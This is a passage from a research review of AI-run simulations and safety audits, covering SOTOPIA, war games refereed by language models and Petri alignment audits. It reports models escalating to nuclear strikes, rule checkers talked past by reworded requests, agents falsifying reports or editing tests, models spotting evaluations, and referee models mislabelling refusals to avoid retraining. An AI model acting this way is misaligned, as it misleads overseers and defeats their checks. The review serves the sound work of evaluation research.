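An agent's score also depends on its partner. In one episode, GPT-4 had to find out whether it had a mutual friend with a stranger, played by Llama 2, and failed because the stranger kept ignoring its questions. A referee that plays a confused colleague could make a tested agent look incompetent in the same way.

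### When one model writes both sides

Many simulations use a single model for all the characters. In the later paper *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how this changes the outcome by comparing three arrangements, using SOTOPIA's scenarios with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In script mode, one model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In agents mode, each character had its own model, which was given only what that character knew. In mindreaders mode, the characters also had separate models, but each model was given the other character's private information as well.

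Characters achieved their goals significantly more often in script mode than in agents mode. For example, when two characters are looking for a mutual friend, a writer who can see both of their friend lists can have one of them mention the shared name first. A person who can see only their own list has to ask about one friend after another. If each list has five names and only one is shared, asking in random order takes three tries on average. In script mode, the shared name first appeared 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% in agents mode. One scripted character, having just met a stranger at a party, immediately asks whether he knows Jacob, their mutual friend.

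The mindreaders arrangement helps to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having a single author. Mindreaders did about as well as scripted characters at finding a mutual friend, so access to the other side's information accounts for most of the scripted characters' advantage on that task. In bargaining, mindreaders did significantly worse than scripted characters. Knowing the other side's limit evidently doesn't produce a deal if the two sides still want different things, whereas a single author can write that one of them gives way. Scripted buyers and sellers reached a deal in 94% of conversations, and separate agents in 30%.

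Like the scriptwriter, a referee that plays the tested agent's colleagues has access to what the scenario is about and what every character is hiding. A colleague may mention the one file the agent needs, or give in because the plot requires it. The referee could also make a task harder, for example by having a guard suspect a plan he couldn't know about. The experiment doesn't measure either effect directly, because its scriptwriter controlled both sides, while a referee doesn't control the tested agent. But it does give evaluators a reason to run important characters on separate models that are given only what those characters would know.

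Human raters found the scripted conversations more natural than those between separate agents, which tended to be wordy and repetitive. Judging the simulations only by these ratings would therefore have favoured the scripted conversations, despite their unrealistic shortcuts.

### Evidence for narrative preference

Narrative preference is a referee's tendency to choose the outcome that makes a fitting story over the one most likely in reality. The 94% deal rate is the best experimental evidence of a preference for agreeable endings. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted episodes and had it play single characters without access to the other side's secrets. Its deal rate rose from 30% to 93%. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, where it had learned to guess a name without the knowledge that made the guess work. The models were already old at the time. The comparison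 is also between two kinds of simulation, so it doesn't show which deal rate is closer to that of real people.

Evidence of leniency towards players is mostly anecdotal. In *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues had eight people play short text adventures in which a model proposed changes to the world and code carried them out. In one adventure, players had to solve a riddle to open a cell door. Two players gave wrong answers, and the model opened the door for both, although the correct answer was in its prompt. The code checked that the door existed and could be unlocked, but left the model to judge the answers. The model also refused a player who tried to put out a wall of fire by playing the guitar to call up a wave, although the player's character could summon water by magic.

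*Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters* (Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, 2025), a master's thesis at UCLouvain in Belgium, tests whether players can persuade a model acting as referee to allow forbidden actions. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont built a fantasy game in which one model checks each proposed action against the rules and the situation before another continues the story. They tried to get forbidden actions past the checking model with eleven tactics. To reach a treasure chest that was out of reach, a player might say that other games allow it, or that the character stretches her arm like a cartoon hero and everyone laughs. The table shows how often the tactics worked overall and how often three of them worked individually.

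| Checking model | All tactics | Rewording | Appeal to authority | Begging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Small | 12.0% | 27% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% | 33% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Emotional appeals hardly ever worked. Rewording the action to disguise it was the most effective tactic overall. The largest model was the easiest to persuade, but four models are too few to generalize about size. The figures for individual tactics are also less reliable than they look. The thesis reports ten prompts per tactic, each sent 20 times, but 200 tries can't produce a rate of exactly one third, so the actual number of tries behind each figure must be different and may be small.

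This is mildly reassuring for the Concordia contest, because Gemma 2 9B, the model that ran it, was the hardest to persuade. It still accepted a quarter of the reworded requests. In a safety test, an agent that describes a forbidden step in innocent terms might succeed where a blunter agent attempting the same step fails, so the test would record different outcomes for the same intention.

The model that checked players' actions in the Belgian game could also be too strict. One player chose a Star Wars theme, and the game produced a spaceship inside a dungeon as the enemy. The checking model then rejected every sword attack because a sword can't damage a spaceship, and the player could not continue. All nine testers had at least one action rejected. Six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, and three did not. So models don't simply allow whatever players try, and the same system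 can be both lenient and strict.

There is less support for the idea that referees prefer dramatic outcomes. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026), which presents the same game and survey, reports that seven of the nine players answered "rather no" when asked whether the game had interesting surprises or twists. The thesis describes a game master that was good at creating atmosphere but poor at producing events. "Shadows" was among the five most common words for three of the four models, but the threats it suggested seldom appeared. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) likewise found that characters written by a model used more adjectives and other modifiers than human players did. These findings concern style and don't show that a model changes its rulings to make a better story.

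A narrower range of stories could still affect a test. When Berlaimont and colleagues had each model write 200 opening plots, the average cosine similarity between the plots' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) was above 0.7 for every model, where 1 is the maximum. Some similarity was inevitable because the theme and main characters stayed the same. But if a referee's 200 scenarios are variations on a few plots, they provide much less evidence than 200 independent scenarios would.

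### Biases in the grader

A model that scores the finished record has its own biases. It may favour the answer it reads first, a longer answer or text that resembles its own writing. Order matters most when a grader compares two answers side by side, and evaluators can test for this effect by swapping the answers. SOTOPIA's grader scores each agent in a single conversation, so this test doesn't directly apply, although the agent that speaks first might still have an advantage.

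A bias towards length is harder to rule out. On SOTOPIA's 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8. A grader that rewarded length or its own style should have favoured GPT-4, but the grader gave GPT-4 4.85 out of 10 for goal completion and the human players about 6. Human raters' scores showed a similar pattern. The grader may still have had a small bias, but it was too weak to hide the human advantage. This result applies to goal completion, where the grader performed best, and is weak evidence about how it scores secrets or social rules.

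More recent figures show how much the choice of model can matter. In the 2025 Belgian experiment, different checking models gave way to persuasion 8 to 22% of the time. In 2026, Seshadri and colleagues found a 9-point difference between models playing the customer. Neither figure isolates a bias for order, length or familiar style, but a smaller difference between two agents could easily come from the choice of referee or grader.

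The risk is greater when the referee, the grader and the tested agent come from one developer. Models trained on similar data are likely to accept the same excuses and miss the same mistakes. The referee may also write characters who respond well to the agent's way of talking. *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a safety evaluation that uses models to write scenarios, play users and judge the answers. A DeepSeek model wrote the test questions, and DeepSeek was also among the systems tested. A model may recognise or answer questions in its own style more easily, though the overlap doesn't prove that the results are biased. The judging model also receives the scenario writer's note on why the situation is risky, which indicates the failure to look for.

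Evaluators can estimate favouritism by having graders from two developers score the same records. Suppose company X's agent is truly d points better than company Y's, and each company's grader adds b points to its own company's agent. X's grader will put X's agent ahead by d + b, and Y's grader will put it ahead by d − b. If these gaps are 12 and 4 points, the true difference is their average, 8, and the bias is half the difference between them, 4. The calculation assumes that both graders are equally biased. Estimating referees' favouritism this way takes more computation, because the agents have to run again with each new referee to produce a new record.

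### Exploring, comparing and predicting

Developers of social simulations don't usually claim that they predict what people will do. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the evidence a simulation needs depends on its use. Researchers who only want to decide which question to study next need much less evidence than someone making a decision with real consequences. They also point out that showing one model is more trustworthy than another is much easier than showing that either is trustworthy on its own. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) makes the practical argument for Concordia that older social simulations needed drastic simplifications, whereas a game master can improvise the open-ended details, so the designer has to code only the mechanics that matter to the research question.

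This is a good defence of exploratory work. If a simulated town election suggests that a smear campaign works best through a candidate's friends, researchers can test the idea on real people. The defence is weaker for comparisons between agents, because a game master swayed by clever wording helps some agents more than others and may change their ranking. The ranking would survive if the game master were too generous to every agent by the same amount. Leaving the details to the game master also assumes that the designer knows beforehand which mechanics matter. If the outcome depends on something that seemed incidental, such as who overheard a conversation, the model will have decided the result by improvising.

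Vezhnevets and colleagues call comparison with new real-world data the "gold standard" for predictions. They also recommend varying the wording of prompts to see whether supposedly irrelevant details change the result. They warn that models may reproduce stereotypes of social groups, and that a model asked to play the prisoner's dilemma has already been trained on many papers about it. The contest's reality-show scenarios included that game, and its organisers did not compare any agents with human players. SOTOPIA did have people play its 20 hardest tasks, which is stronger validation, although those tasks were chosen because they were difficult for models.

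The 2026 comparisons of simulated users with real people further support the critics. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in opposite directions on hard and moderately difficult tasks, which is a problem for comparison as well as prediction. The simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* were much like the agreeable characters in scripted conversations.

Another weakness is that researchers apply validation results to uses the validation did not cover. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put agents through long chains of episodes and concluded that models fall short of people, whose scores stay high. It measures goal completion and believability, and cites the original SOTOPIA study as showing that GPT-4 can stand in for human judges on both. The original study supports this for goal completion, but GPT-4's believability scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with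 human ratings when people played the characters, which is weak support for comparing models with people.

Researchers also use SOTOPIA to train agents. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's scores as the training signal, and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists other work that relied exclusively on SOTOPIA and its hard subset. Such training rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including behaviour it overrates, so a grader that agreed with people about untrained agents may no longer agree with them about trained ones. A grader therefore needs a fresh comparison with human raters whenever agents have trained on its scores. *SOTOPIA-π* did collect new human judgements alongside GPT-4's.

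## International crises played and refereed by language models

In a simulated international crisis, each side reacts to the referee's account of what the last moves achieved. If a country run by a language model launches an attack, the model may be prone to aggression, or the referee may have described a world in which attacking made sense. Researchers have published several such games since 2024, often as warnings about using AI in military planning, and the main result is usually that the players escalated. How much this reveals about the players depends on whether a model, a program, or people who wrote a script in advance decided the consequences of each move.

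### Eight nations and a narrator

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The nations are named after colours, and their histories are loosely based on those of real countries. Orange, for instance, wants to regain lost territory and is on very bad terms with Purple. In each run, a single model plays all eight nations. Each day, every nation chooses up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and may also send messages. All the moves take effect at the same time.

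The consequences come from two sources. A program applies fixed changes to ten quantities, such as each nation's territory, GDP and military capacity. A full invasion, for example, reduces the attacker's military capacity by three units and the victim's by five. Separately, GPT-3.5 performs free adjudication as a narrator, writing a summary of under 150 words about how the day's actions changed relations between the nations. Its prompt includes instructions to make the consequences realistic, but also to "embrace your creativity" and to present its guesses as events that happened. The next day, every nation receives the summary along with the list of actions and the changes in resources.

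The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation, such as peace talks, scores −2, the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. A nation that enlarges its army (4), publicly criticises a rival (12) and opens peace talks (−2) on the same day scores 14. It takes six openings of peace talks to cancel one public criticism, so positive scores come easily.

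The table gives the average daily score per nation over ten runs. In the neutral scenario nothing has happened before day 1. The last column comes from a scenario that opens with Orange invading Purple.

| Model playing the nations | Day 1, neutral | Day 8, neutral | Day 14, neutral | Whole run, neutral | Day 1, after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.85 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 9.78 | 9.18 |
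| GPT-3.5 | 10.15 | 22.18 | 26.02 | 20.87 | 15.62 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.17 | 5.10 | 4.28 | 4.79 | 6.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.23 | 4.65 | 4.22 | 4.44 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.80 | 26.52 | 26.50 | 19.10 | 10.25 |

Scores were higher on the last day than on the first for every model in every scenario, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 used them about once per run. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them about 20 times per run and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All the models also built up their armed forces, which cost them only 0.1% of GDP per unit under the program's rules. These models are now long out of date, but later studies have reused the design.

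### How much the narrator could have contributed

The escalation score counts only actions the nations chose, so the narrator can raise it only by influencing what they choose next.

On day 1 of the neutral scenario, the nations had not yet received a summary from the narrator. All five models still scored above zero, and their day-1 scores were 45 to 57% of their averages for the whole run. The narrator therefore did not contribute to roughly half of the average score. The summaries could have caused the later increase, but the nations were also reacting to each other's actions and messages and to the program's changes to their resources.

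Even a slight effect of the narrator's summaries could matter, because it would recur every day. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over 13 daily steps, equivalent to compound growth of about 7.5% a day. If each summary made the next day's choices 7.5% more severe, the summaries alone would account for the whole rise.

The invasion scenario shows that text of this kind can change how the players act. Rivera and colleagues wrote a paragraph about the invasion and placed it where the narrator's summaries would later appear. Day-1 scores were higher than in the neutral scenario for four of the five models, and Llama 2 Chat's more than tripled. However, that paragraph reported at least 500 deaths, so it was a much stronger stimulus than the two example summaries they print, which mostly repeat the list of actions despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

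The printed summaries do contain some rulings. On one day, Pink chose to form an alliance with Blue, but Blue chose only a defence agreement with Pink, and the narrator reported an alliance. The next day, Purple opened peace negotiations with Orange. The narrator left out Orange's response and concluded that tensions remained high. Another narrator might have had Orange agree to negotiate, and Purple would then have read a different briefing the next morning.

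Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the narrator in every run, for consistency and to save money, and wrote that they didn't expect the choice to affect the results significantly. They tried seven changes to the players' side of the game, such as removing the nations' goals or forbidding messages, but never replaced or removed the narrator. In the variation most relevant to the narrator's influence, they removed the list of past actions, so the nations had to rely on the narrator's summaries. Average scores did not change significantly. Keeping the actions and removing the summaries would have been more informative.

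Ten runs per condition are also too few to detect a moderate effect. GPT-4's average of 9.78 has a 95% margin of error of 2.2. The difference between two such averages has a margin of about 3.1 (√2 × 2.2), so the narrator could change GPT-4's score by a quarter without producing a statistically significant result.

Keeping the same narrator makes the comparison between players fairer, but two players had unusual conditions. GPT-3.5 was the only one that read summaries written by its own model, and GPT-4-Base never saw the list of past actions because its context window was too short. These two scored highest, but they already did so on day 1, so their conditions can't fully explain their scores.

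### Experts and models in the same scripted crisis

Rivera and colleagues contrast their models with people in other war games, who tend to be more cautious, but they had no people play the game they gave the models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people and models directly in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 107 national security experts, divided them into 21 teams, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams facing the same crisis. They ran 80 games with each version of the model set-up.

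In the scenario, Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams advise the US president, first on rules of engagement, including how to use a new AI-controlled weapon. Whatever they recommend, the president sets the weapon to fire automatically, and it kills Chinese crew members by mistake. The teams then plan a response to China, and the researchers randomly assign whether China wants to escalate or keep the status quo. Because the teams' first recommendations don't affect what happens next, nobody has to rule on them, and a team's later choices can't be a reaction to a referee's interpretation of its earlier ones.

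Of the 21 options in the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 13 and GPT-4 chose 8 at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts' rates. With 21 human teams, this comparison could miss fairly large differences. China's posture changed the choices of both people and models, while the crew's training made no difference to either. The weapon's accuracy clearly affected both models' choices, but the experts showed only a tendency in the same direction.

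The models differed from the experts most clearly in how they used the weapon. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let it fire by itself, and GPT-4 was more willing to let it pick targets for a human to approve. But the models were not more aggressive in every respect, since both also chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts, which the researchers rated as de-escalatory. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, the first of which was to protect American lives, even though they also included avoiding escalation.

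A single model wrote the discussion for each simulated team, and the team members rarely disagreed. The researchers call this "farcical harmony", and it resembles the easy agreement in SOTOPIA conversations where one model wrote both sides. Describing every team member as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. But models that decided without a discussion were less aggressive and less like the experts. So even without a referee, the measured aggression depended on how the researchers set up the players.

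The scripted design can't show whether a crisis would spiral, because nothing a team does changes what happens next. The researchers checked whether teams behaved consistently. After an aggressive first move, the probability of an aggressive second move was 91% for the experts and 99% for GPT-4. After a de-escalatory first move, the probabilities of an aggressive second move were 67% and 73%. These figures are high largely because the classification counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending and gathering intelligence at home.

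### Snow Globe: a referee that writes what happens

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, software in which players write whatever plans they like and a model called the control does the work of a human umpire. The simulated world is a history object, an ordered list of text entries, each labelled with the agent that wrote it. Snow Globe keeps no separate record of troops or territory. All players can share one history, or each can have an incomplete version if the game calls for secrets.

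In each round, the control prompts each player model for its plans, giving it the history and a description of its character. The control then turns the plans into a story of the next month or year, which is added to the history for the next round. The control's instructions can include the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", which Hogan and Brennen added so that riots or terrorism could break out without any leader ordering them.

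Hogan and Brennen report two common faults. The control sometimes repeats its text from one move to the next, and it sometimes departs from what the players said they would do, usually by inventing new plans for them. They accept some invention as part of an open-ended game and argue that a model that never hallucinated would be a worse control. That is reasonable for exploring what might happen in a crisis, but in a test of the players, an invented plan could make a cautious model look reckless to anyone who reads only the control's story.

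The main test is a dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a breakaway province. A "dove" leader has instructions to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" has permission to go to war. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, with a single move covering a year. War broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 runs with a dove and a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 14 is unlikely to be.

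Hogan and Brennen present this as evidence that character descriptions affect simulated players, contrary to what Lamparth and colleagues found. But the two studies tested different things and measured different outcomes. A hawk's description tells it to pursue its goal even if this means war, which is closer to an order than to a personality. Lamparth and colleagues counted what players chose, whereas in Snow Globe the control reads both plans and then writes whether war breaks out. The control might start a war that neither side planned, or prevent one that a hawk wanted.

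In the printed example, a game between two doves, the control adds problems that neither leader planned. Both leaders propose talks and economic cooperation, but in the control's account, several of the province's leaders defect to Azuristan, foreign governments threaten sanctions and ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries. In a longer game, both leaders would have to respond to these events.

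### Later games with a model as narrator

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing the nations and a language model again writing the daily update. Adding a short request that the nations think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut it by up to 48%.

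The prompt result is good evidence that the players matter, because only the nations received the extra instruction. It doesn't rule out that the narrator also contributed. Calmer actions on one day give the narrator calmer material for its next summary, so the 57% includes any further effect of those summaries. The temperature result is harder to interpret because Elbaum and Panter don't say whether they also lowered the narrator's temperature.

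Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used a similar design, including a prompted world model, to study which targets models attack. Across 90 simulations, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This rise, like the one in Rivera and colleagues' game, may have happened because the players became more tolerant of harm or because the world model described an increasingly desperate war.

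### Nuclear crises under fixed rules

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. A program made all the rulings. Each turn, both sides announce an intention and then choose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action need not match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions have values from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war, but the players see only verbal descriptions. The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game.

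At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender in training, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules are another likely reason, because a concession widens the gap and so gives away territory, while a more severe action gains it. The scenarios also encourage escalation, and one includes a warning that failure to strike first means certain destruction.

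One rule makes the first use of nuclear weapons especially valuable. A threat against the enemy's cities is worth 850, but the program counts it as 350 until either side has used a nuclear weapon. Against an opponent who chooses 100, the gap is 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 after it, so the strike triples the territorial value of the same threat. Payne intended the rule to stop players from winning with empty threats, but it also gives a player an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, at least if the player can infer the rule from the results.

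A program that referees a war game applies its rules consistently, but the rules may not be neutral. Rivera and colleagues cite research by John Emery, who found that heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in the use of nuclear weapons, perhaps because their rules left out war's non-material harms.

Fixed rules make the differences between players easier to interpret. GPT-5.2's highest action in a game had a median value of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, whereas Claude's stayed around 850 in both. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause of GPT-5.2's change.

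The program also simulates accidents. When a player chooses a nuclear-level action, there is a 5 to 15% chance that the program replaces it with one that is one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 twice ended up waging all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a final warning in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. The program recorded both the choice and the outcome, so Payne could tell that GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action each time, but several of Payne's footnotes say that it chose all-out war.

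Two other studies fix more of the crisis in advance. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same nine rounds of escalating history and chose only the tenth move. Only the language of the prompt varied, so differences in the final choice can't come from a referee. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as human students in four political simulations, and used pre-written moves for countries that nobody played.

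### Separating the player from the referee

The studies also differ in whether "escalation" means something a player chose or something a referee wrote.

| Study | What determined the consequences | What the escalation result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Program for resources, model for relations | Players' choices |
| Elbaum and Panter | Model's daily update | Players' choices |
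| Drinkall | Prompted world model | Players' choices of target |
| Hogan and Brennen | Model | War in the model's story |
| Payne | Program, with random accidents | Choices and outcomes, recorded separately |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Script | Players' choices |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Script for nine rounds | Player's final choice |

The players caused some of the escalation. In Rivera and colleagues' game, they made escalatory choices before the narrator had written anything, and different models behaved very differently under the same narrator or the same rules. But we can't attribute the growth of a crisis over many turns to the players alone, because nobody has measured how much the referee contributed. The wars in Snow Globe are the weakest evidence about the players, since the control decided whether each war happened.

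The missing experiment would pair each player model with several referees. One referee could be a program that only lists the actions and the changes in resources. The others could be narrator models from different developers, including one instructed to avoid drama. If every player escalates more under one narrator, that narrator is adding to the escalation. If the ranking of the players changes with the narrator, then a claim that one model is more aggressive than another holds only for a particular referee.

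This would not be very expensive. Forty runs per combination, four times as many as Rivera and colleagues used, would halve the margin of error. Three players and four referees give 12 combinations, or 480 runs. Each run needs 112 decisions from the nations and at most 14 summaries. The total is about 60,000 model calls, most of them short.

A smaller experiment could measure the direct effect of a single summary. Rivera and colleagues recommend pausing a game just before a player escalates and rerunning that decision many times to see whether the player consistently makes the same choice. Researchers could also change the summary and keep everything else the same. Epstein had new referees rule again on fixed moves, which shows how much the rulings vary but not how players would respond to them. Rerunning the decision would show the response, but only for one day, so it would miss any effect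 that builds up as the players and narrator react to each other.

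## Petri audits: a model that invents the scenario and the tool results

A Petri audit begins with a paragraph, and the referee makes up the rest of the scenario as the audit runs. In most of the crisis games, people had written the full scenario beforehand.

### What the referee and the grader do

One of Petri's built-in seeds tests whether the agent flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The referee uses that seed to invent the user, decide what kind of assistant the agent is and carry on the conversation for up to 30 turns by default. The grader then scores the record from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, giving reasons that cite particular messages.

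Two of Petri's default settings affect the results. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, rollback is on by default and the realism filter is off. When the filter is on, a model checks each of the referee's moves and sends back implausible ones. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced the filter along with rewritten seeds, and together they cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%.

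Anthropic also warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour. If an agent scored 0.6 for deception on seeds that tempt it to deceive and 0 on all others, the same agent would average 0.07 with 20 tempting seeds out of 181 and 0.13 with 40.

### Where the results appear

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on Anthropic's external comparisons using Petri. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its automated behavioural audit found a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour.

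In an exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic adapted its auditing agents to compare the two companies' models directly. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

Neutral ownership doesn't remove the bias of whichever model acts as referee or grader. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran every seed once with a Claude referee and once with a GPT referee, and had models from three companies grade each record. This protects better against favouritism, but it produces 1,086 scores for each tested agent, and evaluators with less money often use a single referee.

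### Counting a behaviour across branches

Suppose the referee asks an agent to falsify a report, and the agent answers that the request looks like a test. The referee rolls back and rewords the request, and the agent refuses. The referee rolls back again, and the agent falsifies the report. The last branch contains misconduct but no suspicion, while the audit as a whole contains both. Averaged over the three branches, each has a rate of one third. Souly and colleagues therefore keep the last-branch, any-branch and average counts separate in the institute's case study.

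The any-branch rate rises with the number of branches. If an agent has a chance p of misbehaving in each branch independently, its chance of doing so at least once in k branches is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran some audits with up to 235 referee turns, which produced a median of nine branches for Claude Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. If p were 5% for both agents, their any-branch rates at those medians would be 37% and 23%. Because refusals prompt rollbacks, an agent that refuses often also has more chances to misbehave.

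The last-branch rate is more useful for judging the referee than for judging the agent. Souly and colleagues use it to compare versions of their audit software, since it measures how well the referee can find a path on which the agent voices no suspicion. They caution that the agent may have voiced suspicion on that path without the referee detecting it.

Later branches also stray from the seed. Ahlqvist and colleagues' graders scored branches from 0 to 1 on how well they followed the seed. First branches averaged 0.85 to 0.88, depending on the agent, while branches from the fourth onwards averaged only 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers switched rollback off for their main experiments, so each of those audits has one branch and one rate.

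### Separating the environment from the task

When the institute's researchers used Petri as released, the referee sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or wrote users who didn't behave like real ones. So they recorded the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and used them to copy its system prompt, tools and way of managing long conversations. The referee still wrote the tool results but no longer designed the tools. When Sonnet 4.5 compared audits from the two versions, it rated those from the original Petri as more test-like 74% of the time.

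One line in the referee's instructions told it to get the agent to "sneakily sabotage the task", which sometimes led it to turn harmless jobs into troubling ones, like the mathematics task that became a homework-solving service. In runs without a simulated user, the referee sent automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped before completing the task. Some agents refused at first but gave in after two or three reminders, so the refusal rate depends partly on how many reminders the referee sends.

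The researchers collected real Claude Code sessions from their own staff to separate the realism of the environment from that of the task. A model summarised the task in each session, and the referee then simulated the same task. Three of the tested models read a real record and a simulated one and said which came from an evaluation. Since both records came from ordinary tasks of the same kind, any difference between them should come from the environment.

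The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the models scored below 50%. That suggests the simulated environment was close to the real one, although a score far below 50% would mean that a model could see a difference but misread it. When the simulated record came from a sabotage scenario instead, all three models identified it more easily, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. For those models, the improved software had removed most of the clues in the environment, but the task still revealed that it was a test.

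### False alarms and biased labels

The institute's researchers reread some of the records flagged as sabotage and found only false alarms, but this check can't reveal sabotage the grader missed. They also had no confirmed sabotage for tuning or testing the grader, a common difficulty with rare behaviour, so their finding of no sabotage depends partly on a grader they couldn't test on a real case.

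Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice outside the simulation, when the institute's staff asked for help with their own research. One of those requests was to format the scenario descriptions for this study. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the frequent refusals in the simulation weren't purely a product of the simulated company.

A grader may also understand a record and still label it wrongly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked Petri's referee to finish each audit by labelling whether the agent had followed its operator's instructions. They told it that a "non-compliant" label would lead developers to train the agent not to refuse. Some referee models described the refusal accurately and then labelled it compliant. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the wrong labels disappeared. Evaluators can reduce this risk by not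 telling the grader what will happen to the labels, and by comparing its labels with its descriptions.

### Realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) turned the institute's side-by-side comparison into a regular measure. In this discriminator test, a judge model reads one audit record and one record of real use and ranks them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. It equals 100% minus the judge's accuracy, so the institute's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%. A simulation indistinguishable from similar real sessions would score about 50%.

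Kissane and colleagues audited Sonnet 4.5 on five debugging jobs. Each included a test that no correct code could pass and an instruction not to change the tests, to see whether the agent would cheat by changing them. When the referee could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the share of audits that a judge failed to detect rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits, at least for this behaviour. But an agent might behave differently only when it is almost certain that it is in real use, and these audits can't rule that out because a judge still detects about two-thirds of them.

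When the audits used real material, the judge's written reasoning cited an overly clean environment as a sign of an audit much less often, and inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the referee had more trouble keeping track of the richer environments. This is consistent with EnvSimBench, where models made more mistakes on actions that changed more facts.

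The task was also the main problem in a scenario where the agent learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to prevent it. Adding real material to the original seed left the win rate against a mixture of real coding sessions and chats near 0%. Rewriting the seed to make the situation more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%.

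Part of the difficulty comes from the judge, Sonnet 4.5, which consistently ranked real chats containing harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. A harmful scenario can therefore get a low win rate because the judge treats such requests as rare, even if the scenario closely resembles real ones. A fair comparison would be with real use that has similar stakes, which is hard to find.

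### Critique refinement and a real coding harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues improve the simulation one move at a time with a method they call critique refinement. The referee drafts its next move, such as an email or a tool result. Another copy of the tested model explains how to make the draft more realistic, and the referee revises it. The tested model then picks whichever version looks more like real use. In the main set-up, the referee works on four drafts in parallel and revises each twice. The four winners then compete in a knockout, and the agent sees only the final winner.

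The researchers' other method, DISH, runs the agent inside its own developer's coding software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. This software, the harness, supplies the real system prompt and tool definitions. The referee still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

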